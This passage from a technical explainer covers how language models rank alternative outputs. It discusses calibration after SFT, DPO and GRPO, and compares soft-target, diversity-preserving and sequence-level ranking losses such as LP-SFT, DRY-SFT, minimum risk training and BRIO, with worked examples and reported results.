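To label a token, the researchers added it to the text so far and let the model complete the output greedily. Another language model then scored the result's grammar, meaning and overall quality out of 10. One test continued a story from the word "In". The most probable token led to a story beginning "In 2045", which scored 10. The token at rank 208 produced the misspelling "Ineeded" and scored 7. But the tokens at ranks 507 and 10,002, which produced "Inebriated" and "In Eco-Station 42", both scored 10.

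This matters for decoding because many methods sort tokens by probability and discard those below a cutoff. Precision is the share of the remaining tokens that are valid, and recall is the share of valid continuations that remain possible. In the story task, as the cutoff moved down the list, precision fell sharply near the top, while recall was still rising slowly far down.

The researchers also followed the branches for three steps, trying 100 tokens at each, and looked for the best cutoff at every point. Even the best cutoffs lost precision or recall, and the trade-off got worse at each step. Larger models did only slightly better.

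Labelling errors may explain some of the mixing. The judge model agreed with human labels on only 80.9% of 100 outputs, and errors at that rate would make even a perfectly ordered list look mixed. Still, when the researchers limited the first two sampling steps to tokens labelled valid, the average diversity of meaning was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff. The results varied widely between tasks, but the gain suggests that the low-ranked valid tokens led to different outputs.

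### How small losses compound

A complete output stays valid only if every token is valid, so the precision for whole outputs is the product of the precisions at each step. Recall multiplies in the same way. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a step hard if any cutoff that keeps the loss of precision below η must lose at least ρ of recall, with both losses measured as negative logarithms. If there are at least m hard steps and whole outputs must be valid with probability 1 − δ (here δ is the permitted share of invalid outputs), then

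recall ≤ exp(−ρ × max[0, m + ln(1 − δ)/η])

For example, suppose that keeping 99% precision at a hard step excludes at least 10% of the valid continuations. Then η is 0.01005 and ρ is 0.105. If 90% of complete outputs must be valid, the cutoff can be relaxed at only about ten steps. At most 37% of valid outputs then remain reachable with 20 hard steps, and at most 0.008% with 100.

The theorem doesn't show how many steps are hard in practice, and the experiments went only three steps deep. The theorem also applies only to methods that choose evenly among the tokens above a cutoff. Ordinary sampling without a cutoff can reach every output, though it may almost never produce the rare ones.

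### When the order is right but the shape is wrong

Tasks with a known set of valid answers can be scored without a judge. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name a random US state, the valid tokens ranked first. A cutoff given only the number of valid tokens at each step achieved perfect validity and diversity. Ordinary sampling did not, because the model concentrated its probability on a few states. Raising the temperature spread the probability more evenly, but much of it went to invalid answers before the states became equally likely. Similarly, GPT-5.5 usually answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

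A second theorem explains the temperature result in a simplified case where valid tokens always rank first and probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. As the required validity approaches 100%, the model loses at least half its diversity at each step with more than one valid choice. Ten such steps would leave it with at most about 0.1% of full diversity.

### Do the two findings conflict?

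Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration and Banayeeanzade and colleagues found bad calibration, but they measured different things. Banayeeanzade and colleagues write that their use of "calibration" is not directly related to calibrated confidence.

One difference is the part of the distribution they examined. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the total probability of the most common meaning, averaged over thousands of questions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested individual tokens after a single prefix, including many with tiny probabilities. A model can get the total for the most common meaning right while getting individual tokens wrong, because swapping the probabilities of two rare tokens barely affects that total.

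They also used different standards of correctness. Maximum likelihood training rewards a model for matching how often outputs occur, whether or not they are valid. Suppose writers begin stories in 20,000 valid ways, which together account for 99% of openings, and make 100 different typing errors, which account for the other 1%. If each group's share is divided evenly, each valid opening has a probability of about 0.00005 and each typing error has a probability of 0.0001. A model that matched these frequencies perfectly would rank every typing error above every valid opening. It would be calibrated in Nakkiran and colleagues' sense but fail the order test completely.

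The tests of shape have the same complication. They treat all valid answers as equally good, so a model that copied people's uneven choices would fail. They also mostly use instruction-tuned models, whose probabilities partly reflect later training.

So the findings are compatible, but good calibration does not show that a model ranks alternatives well. Averaging over many examples can calibrate a model's confidence in its most common answer and still leave the less common ones badly ordered. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also saw poor ordering in complete outputs, with working and faulty solutions to one programming problem mixed throughout the ranking. They did not compare training losses, so their results can't show how much of the disorder comes from the one-point target, how much from scarce data, and how much from the difference between frequency and validity.

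### After preference training and reinforcement learning

The training that follows SFT often makes models overconfident. In an early example that OpenAI published in 2023, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with only SFT were fairly well calibrated, while a version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) was significantly worse. This fits the theory, because SFT uses cross-entropy on the outputs and DPO doesn't.

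Xiao and colleagues attribute the change to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer one response to another, a calibrated model would give the preferred response 70% of the pair's combined probability, but preference training may push its share close to 100%. They argue that the same effect appears in multiple-choice questions, where the model strongly favours one option whether or not it is correct. The preference-trained models they tested had an ECE between 14.22% and 20.10%. Further fine-tuning on questions and answers reduced it to between 2.39% and 6.51%.

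In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) made a more controlled comparison by taking Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and training it further on the same data with SFT, DPO or GRPO. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average scores more probable. SFT reduced the average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so the improvement may not extend to unfamiliar ones. For open-ended answers, confidence was the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct, not the probability of the answer itself.

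GRPO's scoring rule helps explain the overconfidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone does not depend on the model's confidence. If all the sampled answers to a question are wrong, they all score zero, so none is below average and the update does not make them less likely. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The model's calibration error on a mathematics competition rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though its reasoning became more accurate.

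Large commercial models also have poor calibration over meanings. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) drew 50 answers per question from five such models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used half the answers to find the most common meaning and the other half to measure its frequency, because using the same answers for both tends to overstate confidence. The ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's most common answer accounted for about 83% of its responses on average but was correct for only 48% of questions.

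The base models in Nakkiran and colleagues' study were well calibrated on the same dataset, which is consistent with later training harming calibration. But Wang and colleagues could not test this directly because they had no access to the base versions of the commercial models.

### Attempts to restore calibration

One remedy is to reward honest statements of confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reward called RLCR, in which the model states a confidence c along with its answer:

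R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating full confidence earns an average reward of 0.20, while stating 60% earns 0.36, the highest possible average. But the model learns only from the confidence values it states during training. Another limitation is that the reward applies to a number written after the answer, so a model could learn to state its confidence accurately while its probabilities for the answers themselves remained too concentrated.

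*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead changes the model's answer probabilities through training. Its method scores each response on both its correctness and its agreement in meaning with the other responses.

Researchers disagree about whether improving calibration has to lower accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing reinforcement learning methods improved calibration but lowered accuracy. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a modified training objective prevented the loss of calibration in two Qwen2.5-Math models, with accuracy equal to or better than GRPO's. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blends the parameters of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version, which requires no further training. Some blends kept high accuracy and recovered part of the base model's calibration.

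## Do softer or more numerous targets solve the problem?

A one-point target gives every alternative to the reference zero probability, so it does not train the model to rank them. Any target that moves some probability off the reference does supervise their ranking. Whether this helps depends on how the target divides that probability among the alternatives and where that division comes from.

For example, a model with a vocabulary of only four words might predict the last word of the reference "Police arrested two men" by giving "men" a probability of 0.50, "suspects" 0.30, "women" 0.15 and "trees" 0.05. "Suspects" would also be accurate, but "women" would be false. The table shows four possible targets, with made-up numbers in the last two columns.

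| Next word | One-point | Label smoothing | Similarity to "men" | Good teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| men (reference) | 1 | 0.925 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| suspects (accurate) | 0 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| women (false) | 0 | 0.025 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| trees (nonsense) | 0 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing mixes the one-point target with a uniform distribution over the K tokens in the vocabulary:

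target(v) = (1 − ε) × 1[v = reference] + ε/K

The column in the table uses ε = 0.1. *Towards noise contrastive estimation with soft targets for conditional models* (Hugger and Uhlmann, 2024) describes the method as a remedy for overconfidence in classifiers trained on one-hot labels. With a one-point target, raising the probability of "men" always lowers the loss, but with the smoothed target, the loss is lowest, at 0.349, when "men" has probability 0.925. It rises to 0.437 if the model gives "men" 0.99 and splits the rest evenly.

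The label-smoothed loss is 0.794 whether the model gives "suspects" 0.30 and "women" 0.15 or the other way round. The model that minimizes this loss gives "suspects", "women" and "trees" 0.025 each. Label smoothing provides no information about the alternatives except that they are not the reference, which may be why BART could barely rank its own summaries despite being trained with it.

### Targets based on similarity

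A more informative target gives more probability to alternatives that resemble the reference. Reward augmented maximum likelihood, the method Norouzi and colleagues proposed in 2016, does this for whole outputs:

target(y) = exp(s(y, r)/τ) / Σ exp(s(y′, r)/τ)

Here s scores an output against the reference r, and τ controls how far the target spreads. Training draws outputs from this distribution and treats each one as a reference, so the model also learns from prefixes that the original reference doesn't contain.

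The score determines the order of the alternatives, so any mistakes in the score carry over into the order. On the simple version of ROUGE, the reference "Police arrested two men" scores 1, the false "Police arrested two women" 0.75 and the accurate "Officers arrested a pair of men" 0.5. If these were the only outputs and τ were 0.25, their target probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model would learn to give the false sentence a higher probability than the accurate paraphrase.

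Semantic label smoothing spreads probability only over related tokens or sequences. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) traces this idea to Elbayad and colleagues (2018) and lists several later versions, including one that ranks tokens by the similarity of their embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent words. Embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear. "Men" and "women" appear in very similar contexts, so a target based on embeddings can easily favour "women" over "suspects", as in the table.

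### Distillation

In distillation for text, the target at each position is the teacher model's full next-token distribution:

L = −Σ teacher(v) × log p(v)

With the teacher in the table, the loss is 0.943 for the model that prefers "suspects" to "women" and 1.158 for a model with those two probabilities swapped. Distillation therefore teaches an order, and this information helped the image classifiers in experiments by Zhao, Cui and their co-authors.

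The student can only learn the teacher's ranking of outputs. A teacher trained by maximum likelihood learned that ranking by generalising from similar examples, so the teacher may have the same faults as any other model trained that way. A teacher also trained on preferences can pass on what it learned from comparing responses, but those comparisons took place during the teacher's training.

### Several references per input

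Collecting more references for each input leaves the loss unchanged and lets the model learn how to rank different outputs from how often each one appears. People rarely write dozens of answers to the same prompt, so researchers often use a model to generate them.

If a model simply samples its own references, it learns almost nothing from them. Suppose it gives output k a probability of p_k. Output k is then the reference in a share p_k of the samples, so the average derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is p_k − p_k, or zero.

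Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, avoid this by having the model write five solutions to each programming problem. Each prompt after the first includes the earlier solutions and asks for a different one. The researchers then remove the earlier solutions from the prompts and fine-tune the model on all five, without checking whether they work. They call the method DRY-SFT.

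They tested it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with three sets of programming problems, using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct:

| Problem set | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@100, before → after | Change in pass@100 with independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% → 73.5% | 85.1% → 96.0% | +0.7 points |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% → 64.8% | 74.9% → 87.4% | +1.8 points |
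| DS-1000 | 35.7% → 29.3% | 50.7% → 63.2% | −3.4 points |

The last column comes from a control in which the model wrote its five solutions independently. The changes in that column are small, as expected from the cancellation. DRY-SFT also worked on problems left out of training, so the model had not just memorised solutions. In total, it solved 244 of the 600 problems that the original model had failed in all 200 attempts.

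The new information comes from the model itself, which could already write these solutions when it saw its earlier ones. DRY-SFT made them likely even when the model didn't see the earlier ones. This makes more good alternatives available, but the method also treats faulty solutions as references, so it doesn't teach the model which solutions are good. After training, a single attempt was less likely to succeed.

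### Exact distributions or samples from them

If the true distribution is known, researchers can test whether a soft target teaches more than repeated one-point targets. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested this using requests for one random number from a stated distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and spread. They fine-tuned 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on both kinds of target.

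The soft-target version calculates the correct probability of every next token. Suppose the valid answers are 10, 12 and 20, all equally likely, and each digit is a token. The first token should be "1" with probability 2/3 and "2" with probability 1/3. After "1", the next token should be "0" or "2" with probability 1/2 each. In general, a token's probability is the total probability of the answers that continue with it, divided by the total probability of all answers that are still possible.

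The sampled version draws complete answers from the same distribution and trains on them with ordinary cross-entropy. It uses 32 draws per prompt, spread over two passes through the data.

Both versions made the models much better at sampling, including from 12 types of distribution they hadn't trained on. A typical model's error, measured by how far its samples would have to move to match the correct distribution, fell by a factor of two to four. The two versions performed similarly.

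The sampled version had taken about ten times as many training steps, so Baldelli and colleagues retrained four models with soft targets for about as long. The table gives the divergence between the correct next-token probabilities and the model's, on the unfamiliar distributions:

| Model | Before | Soft, 189 steps | Soft, 2,016 steps | Sampled, 1,988 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.52 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
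| Qwen3-14B | 3.27 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6.24 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The mathematics of the loss predicts this near-tie, because sampled one-point targets average out to the distribution they come from, as in the example of the 1,000 news articles. One-point targets are therefore not harmful in themselves if there are enough of them and they come from the right distribution.

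The experiment doesn't show that one reference per input is enough. Every sampled run used 32 draws per prompt, and the 1,988 prompts covered only 24 types of distribution, so the model could also pool what it learned across prompts. The soft targets may need fewer steps, but the researchers didn't test a shorter sampled run.

It also covers a task in which being correct means only giving each answer with the right frequency, and results on other tasks were mixed. When asked for things like a random city or animal, eight of the 12 models gave a significantly wider range of answers after either kind of training. But GPT-OSS-20B's answers to open-ended requests became more varied and less useful, and after the sampled version it recommended a "2023 Honda Escape Hybrid Convertible", a car that doesn't exist. Its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 62% to 2% or 3%. Baldelli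 and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may have caused such losses, which were worst in the smaller models.

### GEM and TOFU

Two other methods keep the single reference and change how hard cross-entropy pushes. GEM, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the loss

L = −log p(reference) + Σ p_β(v) × log p(v)

Here p_β is a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, made by raising each probability to the power 1/β and rescaling, with β between 0 and 1. Training treats this copy as fixed. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that the gradient is the same as that of a cross-entropy computed on the sharpened distribution. The derivative for each token's logit is therefore

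p_β(v) − 1[v = reference]

With β = 0.7, the sharpened probabilities in the example are 0.59 for "men", 0.28 for "suspects", 0.11 for "women" and 0.02 for "trees". A step of size 1 raises the logit of "men" by 0.41, compared with 0.50 under cross-entropy, and lowers the others by less than cross-entropy would. The increase also shrinks sooner as the reference token becomes more likely. With two tokens, for example, the sharpened probability of the reference reaches 0.99 when its actual probability is only 0.96.

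Klypa and Cherednichenko's own method, the tempered focal (TOFU) loss, multiplies GEM's gradient by a weight that depends on p, the model's current probability for the reference token:

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ × p × (1 − p)^(γ−1) × log p

If γ is 2, the weight is 1.22 for a token with probability 0.1, 0.60 at 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.9. Tokens the model already predicts well hardly count, so rare patterns in the data have more influence.

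GEM and TOFU both preserved diversity better than cross-entropy. Klypa and Cherednichenko measured overlap between a model's responses to the same prompt with Self-BLEU, where lower scores mean more variety. For short stories by a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the score was 11.4 before fine-tuning, 22.5 after cross-entropy, 14.3 after GEM and 12.7 after TOFU. A language model rated the stories' quality at 4.8 out of 5 after cross-entropy and 4.6 after either GEM or TOFU.

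Neither loss uses any information about the alternatives except the model's current probabilities. If "suspects" and "women" swapped probabilities, they would also swap updates. The results on the mathematics dataset GSM8K reflect this. TOFU raised the share of problems that Qwen-2.5-Math-7B solved at least once from 81.7% to 88.0%, but lowered the average success rate of its attempts from 60.1% to 46.8%.

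The extra variety may still be useful if later training can sort the good outputs from the bad. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) encourages diversity more at some tokens than at others during fine-tuning, then applies reinforcement learning. Average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks were 2.06 points higher than with cross-entropy for one model and 1.20 points higher for another.

### LP-SFT

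A pretrained model already assigns relative probabilities to the alternatives, and fine-tuning can erase this information. In one worked algebra solution, a base model gave "divide", "let" and "we" a probability of one third each after the word "Now". All three make sense there, but cross-entropy training lowers the probability of the two that are not in the reference. LP-SFT, which Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, is designed to preserve the relative probabilities of such alternatives.

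At each position, it takes the base model's ten most probable tokens and removes the reference token if it is among them. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to sum to 1, once for the base model (q̂) and once for the model in training (p̂). The loss is

L = Σ [−log p(reference token) + μ × KL(q̂ ‖ p̂)]

where the sum runs over positions and μ, normally 1, sets the strength of the second term. For a token w in the set, the derivative of the KL term with respect to its logit is

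p(w)/P − q(w)/Q

P and Q are the total probabilities that the current model and the base model give to the set. The derivative is zero for the reference and for every token outside the set, so the second term doesn't directly counteract the rise of the reference.

If the base model in the example gives "suspects" a probability of 0.30 and "women" 0.15, leaving out "trees" and rescaling gives 0.667 and 0.333. One cross-entropy step of size 1 changes these rescaled values to 0.633 and 0.367. The new term then has derivatives of −0.034 for "suspects" and +0.034 for "women", so it raises "suspects" and lowers "women" until the 2:1 ratio returns. If the base model had preferred "women", the same term would have preserved that preference even though "women" is false.

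Leaving the reference token out of the set matters. Suppose the base model gives the reference and two alternatives a probability of one third each. If all three stayed in the set, training would stop raising the reference's probability once it reached 0.67.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on general instructions (UltraFeedback), code (Magicoder), mathematics (NuminaMath) and a mixture of the three. The table gives the average of nine scores on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the average was 66.79.

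| Training data | Cross-entropy | GEM | LP-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 58.55 | 57.38 | 65.32 |
| General instructions | 57.31 | 57.49 | 63.49 |
| Code | 60.72 | 61.60 | 63.94 |
| Mathematics | 65.85 | 64.52 | 66.84 |

LP-SFT had the highest average in every run, but it exceeded the base model only in the mathematics run, by 0.05 points. Its main benefit is less forgetting. For example, the base model's single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 was 69.5%, and training on the mixture reduced it to 64.2% with LP-SFT and 51.6% with cross-entropy.

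The researchers measured what share of the tokens to which the base model gave a probability of at least 5% fell below 0.1% after fine-tuning. Across three models trained on general instructions, the share was between 3.7% and 13.3% with cross-entropy and between 0.8% and 1.8% with LP-SFT. Most of the alternatives therefore remained available even after ordinary cross-entropy fine-tuning, but this measure does not assess whether they were ranked correctly.

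One of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B, did better at mathematics when trained with cross-entropy, solving 10.8% of MATH-500 problems on a single attempt compared with 9.4% for LP-SFT. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger base models have more reliable preferences. If so, LP-SFT is least helpful for weaker base models, whose preferences need the most correction.

### Credit for the same meaning

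Concept-level targets try to distinguish a synonym from a mistake. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, collect the model's 100 most probable tokens at each noun, verb or adjective and keep those that mean the same as the original word in that sentence. They select them either by comparing embeddings or by asking an instruction-tuned version of the model. The loss for a set T of acceptable words is

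L = −log Σ p(v), summed over the words v in T

Suppose a sentence says that stickers can be "placed" on a surface, and the model gives "placed" a probability of 0.30, "attached" 0.15 and "removed" 0.20. Cross-entropy lowers the logits of both "attached" and "removed", because its one-point target gives both a probability of zero. If T contains "placed" and "attached", the concept loss raises the logit of "attached" by 0.18 and lowers that of "removed" by 0.20.

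However, the loss still does not supervise the ranking of words within the set. It depends only on the total probability of T, so any division of that probability between "placed" and "attached" gives the same loss. Zhang and colleagues can mix the concept loss with ordinary cross-entropy, which favours the original word.

They trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The concept loss brought the models' similarity scores for pairs of sentences closer to human judgments and improved results on questions about science and general knowledge, but not on commonsense questions. When random words replaced the synonyms, the similarity scores got worse as the weight on the concept loss increased, so the benefit came from the synonyms' meanings and not just from a softer target.

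Zheng and Shani go further by giving each synonym its own weight. They built a fixed list of 9,061 concepts from groups of words that a large language model had classified as interchangeable in context. In one example, the original text continues "practice the following sun" with "safety", and the language model kept "protection", "prevention" and "care" from 43 candidates. It had accepted "protection" in all 25 sentences the researchers checked and "care" in only two, so "protection" received far more weight.

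After training with this loss, a Llama model with a billion parameters gave "protection" a probability of 42.1% and "safety" 25.5%. After ordinary training on the same text, the probabilities were 38.6% and 34.0%. But the loss also gives some credit to every other word in the same concept, including "security", which the judge had rejected for this sentence. The effect on "security" was tiny because the model already gave it a very low probability.

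These methods get their information from a model's estimate of which words are interchangeable. They also work only with single tokens, so they can credit "suspects" in place of "men" but not "a pair of men" in place of "two men".

### Is plain fine-tuning enough?

Changing the loss may be unnecessary if more data of the right kind can restore diversity. Skobelev and colleagues argue this against methods such as GEM and TOFU. They found that plain SFT on more than about 3,000 survey answers brought diversity within 10% of the human level. The results of Baldelli and colleagues and of DRY-SFT support this argument, since both used ordinary cross-entropy on better samples. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues similarly about performance on new tasks, where varied prompts and worked-out reasoning closed much of the gap that others had attributed to the loss.

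The argument is convincing when the goal is to match the people who wrote the data and there is enough data, but it is weaker when the goal is to keep abilities that the data doesn't cover. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 examples, yet ordinary fine-tuning on it lowered Qwen3-14B's average score by more than nine points. It is not clear that more examples of the same kind would restore the model's mathematical ability.

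More data also can't make an output's frequency match its quality, and neither can a softer target unless its source already contains information about which outputs are better. Methods that work one token at a time also usually train the model's predictions only after prefixes of the reference. For example, LP-SFT might preserve the probability of "Officers" as an alternative to "Police" at the start of the summary, but the loss on that example still doesn't cover anything the model writes after "Officers".

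Extra references and reward augmented maximum likelihood cover other openings, but only those of outputs in the training set. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the outputs and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at each step, so training also covers the student's own mistakes. The student still learns how the teacher would continue from each point, and the loss does not compare the two finished summaries with each other.

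## How do losses that compare whole outputs supply the missing signal?

A sequence-level loss compares several finished outputs for the same input, which neither cross-entropy nor distillation does. Methods of this kind usually start from a model that has already been through maximum likelihood training, and they follow much the same procedure:

1. A model generates candidates for each training input, typically between 5 and 100.
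2. A metric gives each candidate a quality score, often by comparing it with the reference.
3. Training adjusts the model so that its probabilities follow the scores.
4. An extra term, either cross-entropy or a KL divergence, keeps the model's predictions on the reference from deteriorating.

Because the loss includes the log-probability of each whole candidate, it also trains the model's predictions after a candidate departs from the reference, which cross-entropy on the reference does not do.

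### Expected risk

The expected-risk loss is the average cost of the candidates, weighted by the model's probabilities:

L = Σ cost(u) × p(u) / Σ p(u′)

Both sums run over the candidates, and the cost again measures error. Suppose the only candidates are the accurate paraphrase A, with a cost of 0.2, and the falsehood B, with a cost of 0.8. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15 has a loss of 0.40. Swapping the probabilities raises the loss to 0.60. Cross-entropy on the reference is 0.693 in both cases.

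The derivative of the loss with respect to a candidate's log-probability is that candidate's share of the candidates' total probability, multiplied by its cost minus the average cost. In the first model this is −0.133 for A and +0.133 for B, so a training step raises A's probability and lowers B's. Because the cost enters only as a fixed number, researchers can train on metrics that have no derivative, such as BLEU.

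Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought this loss from older statistical systems to neural ones. They illustrate it with four models and three candidates, whose costs are negative numbers because they use the negative of a quality score:

| Candidate | Cost | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
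| Middle | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Worst | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Expected risk | | −0.50 | −0.61 | −0.71 | −0.83 |

The risk falls as the order improves from Model 1 to Model 3, but it falls further in Model 4 only because that model puts more probability on the best candidate. A model with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 would have a risk of −0.81, which is lower than Model 3's, despite ranking the worst candidate above the middle one. The risk is lowest when a model puts all its probability on the best candidate, as Volkovs and colleagues noted for the same loss in 2011. Expected risk therefore provides information about which alternatives are better, but its optimum is still a single point.

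Whole sentences differ so much in probability that one candidate can take nearly all the weight after normalising. If two translations have log-probabilities of −20 and −40, the first is about 485 million times as probable. Shen and colleagues therefore raise each probability to a small power before normalising. With their chosen power of 0.005, the ratio shrinks to about 1.1. BLEU was very sensitive to this power and fell dramatically at 0.1.

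With up to 100 sampled translations per sentence, expected-risk training raised Chinese–English scores by as much as 7.2 BLEU, English–French scores by 1.4 and English–German scores by 1.6. Two people also compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which system had produced each one. One preferred the expected-risk version for 54% of the sentences and the maximum likelihood version for 22%, and the other preferred them for 53% and 25%. Shen and colleagues suggest that Chinese–English gained more partly because its datasets have four references per sentence, while the others have one.

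The gains were smaller when Edunov and colleagues started from stronger models. On German–English translation, expected risk raised BLEU from 32.23 to 32.84. On a much larger English–French dataset, it added 0.37 BLEU, but only 0.2 after they improved the network.

Four other sequence-level losses tested on German–English scored between 32.55 and 32.71. One of them, which scored 32.68, only raises the best candidate's share of the total probability and does not rank the others, so most of the improvement on this task did not depend on a full ranking.

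### Rank and margin losses

A rank loss has no one-point optimum. The version that Zhao and colleagues use in SLiC takes a better candidate y₊ and a worse one y₋ and computes

L = max[0, β − log P(y₊) + log P(y₋)]

With a margin β of 0.5, the loss is zero when the good output is at least e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable as the bad one. If the good output has a probability of 0.30 and the bad one 0.15, their log-probabilities differ by 0.693, which exceeds the margin, so the loss is 0. If the probabilities are swapped, the loss is 0.5 + 0.693, or 1.193. Training then pushes the good output's log-probability up and the bad one's down with equal force until the good output's is higher by at least 0.5.

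Zhao and colleagues also test a margin loss that multiplies β by the difference in quality, so the required gap is small when two outputs are nearly equal in quality. With β = 0.5 and quality scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the required gap is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30, and the swapped model's loss is 0.993.

BRIO, the method of Liu and colleagues, applies the idea to a whole list of candidates, sorted from best to worst:

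L = Σ max[0, f(Sⱼ) − f(Sᵢ) + (j − i) × λ], summed over all pairs with i < j

The required gap grows with the difference in rank. Here f is a summary's log-probability, corrected for its length |S|:

f(S) = log P(S) / |S|^α

Without this correction, a 10-token summary with a log-probability of −6 would rank above a 20-token summary with a log-probability of −9. With α = 1, their scores are −0.60 and −0.45, so the longer summary ranks higher.

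Suppose three candidates, listed from best to worst, have scores of −0.50, −0.45 and −0.60, and λ is 0.1. The best candidate trails the second by 0.05 when it should lead by 0.10, which adds 0.15 to the loss. It leads the third by 0.10, but the required gap for two ranks is 0.20, which adds 0.10. The second leads the third by 0.15, more than the required 0.10, so this pair adds nothing and the total loss is 0.25.

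The loss compares every pair of outputs, so a model cannot reach zero loss just by scoring one output far above the rest. Swapping the scores of two other candidates, A and B, still changes the loss when the reference scores far above both. The same swap would not change a margin loss that compares each candidate only with a single best output.

### Why cross-entropy stays

All of these losses depend only on how the candidates compare with one another. A model that cut the probabilities of the good and bad outputs from 0.30 and 0.15 to 0.0030 and 0.0015 would still have a rank loss of 0, and the probability it took away could go to gibberish. Cross-entropy on the reference prevents this by penalising a low absolute probability for at least one good output. BRIO's full loss is

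L = cross-entropy + γ × ranking loss

Liu and colleagues varied the weight γ for BART on the CNN and Daily Mail articles:

| γ | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary BART) | 44.29 |
| 0.1 | 45.08 |
| 1 | 46.01 |
| 10 | 47.22 |
| 100 | 47.78 |
| 1,000 | 46.83 |

The ranking loss helped even when it had 100 times the weight of cross-entropy, but the gain was smaller at 1,000 times. A model trained with the ranking loss alone could no longer write summaries, though it could still rank them, and using it to choose among BART's candidates gave a ROUGE-1 of 47.28. Ranking finished summaries is evidently a different skill from predicting the next word well, and a model that writes one token at a time needs both.

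Other experiments suggest that the extra term is less essential. When Zhao and colleagues removed it from SLiC, about 85% of the improvement remained. In Edunov and colleagues' German–English experiments, the token-level baseline scored 32.21, expected risk alone scored 32.45, and a weighted combination of the two scored 32.85. SLiC's rank loss may be safer on its own because it falls to zero once a pair is correctly ordered, which leaves the model near its starting point. That explanation is untested, and the methods also differ in their networks and settings.

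SLiC can also replace cross-entropy with a KL divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original fine-tuned model at each position of the reference. The two worked about equally well, with relative gains of 4.09% for the KL term and 4.06% for cross-entropy. Either term therefore seems to help more by keeping the model close to the original fine-tuned one than by training it further on the reference.

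### What BRIO changed

The best BRIO summariser raised ROUGE-1 by 3.5 points on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. It also raised the score from BART's 55.78 to 57.75 on *New York Times* articles, and from PEGASUS's 47.46 to 49.07 on BBC articles.

BRIO's probabilities also followed quality more closely than BART's. When each model scored its own candidates, the rank correlation between probability and ROUGE was 0.047 for BART and 0.184 for BRIO. In a fairer comparison, where both models scored the same PEGASUS candidates, the correlation rose from 0.12 to 0.28, which is a clear improvement but still weak. BRIO's ranking accuracy of 79.63% looks more impressive because it comes from an easier test, in which the model only has to separate the best candidate from the worst.

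Token calibration also improved, although the ranking loss isn't designed to improve it. The expected calibration error fell from 0.410 to 0.272 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 0.237 to 0.142 on the BBC ones. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, BART's average confidence in its tokens was 0.74 and its accuracy was 0.37, compared with 0.67 and 0.43 for BRIO. Liu and colleagues counted a token as correct only if it matched the reference summary, so valid paraphrases counted as errors. This probably exaggerates both models' overconfidence.

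The comparisons also removed the phrase "click here", which BART tended to write but which never appeared in BRIO's test summaries. Liu and colleagues think this is because candidates with the phrase rarely scored well on ROUGE, so training made them less probable. A comparison between candidates can penalise the phrase whenever the reference doesn't contain it.

### Wider beams stop hurting

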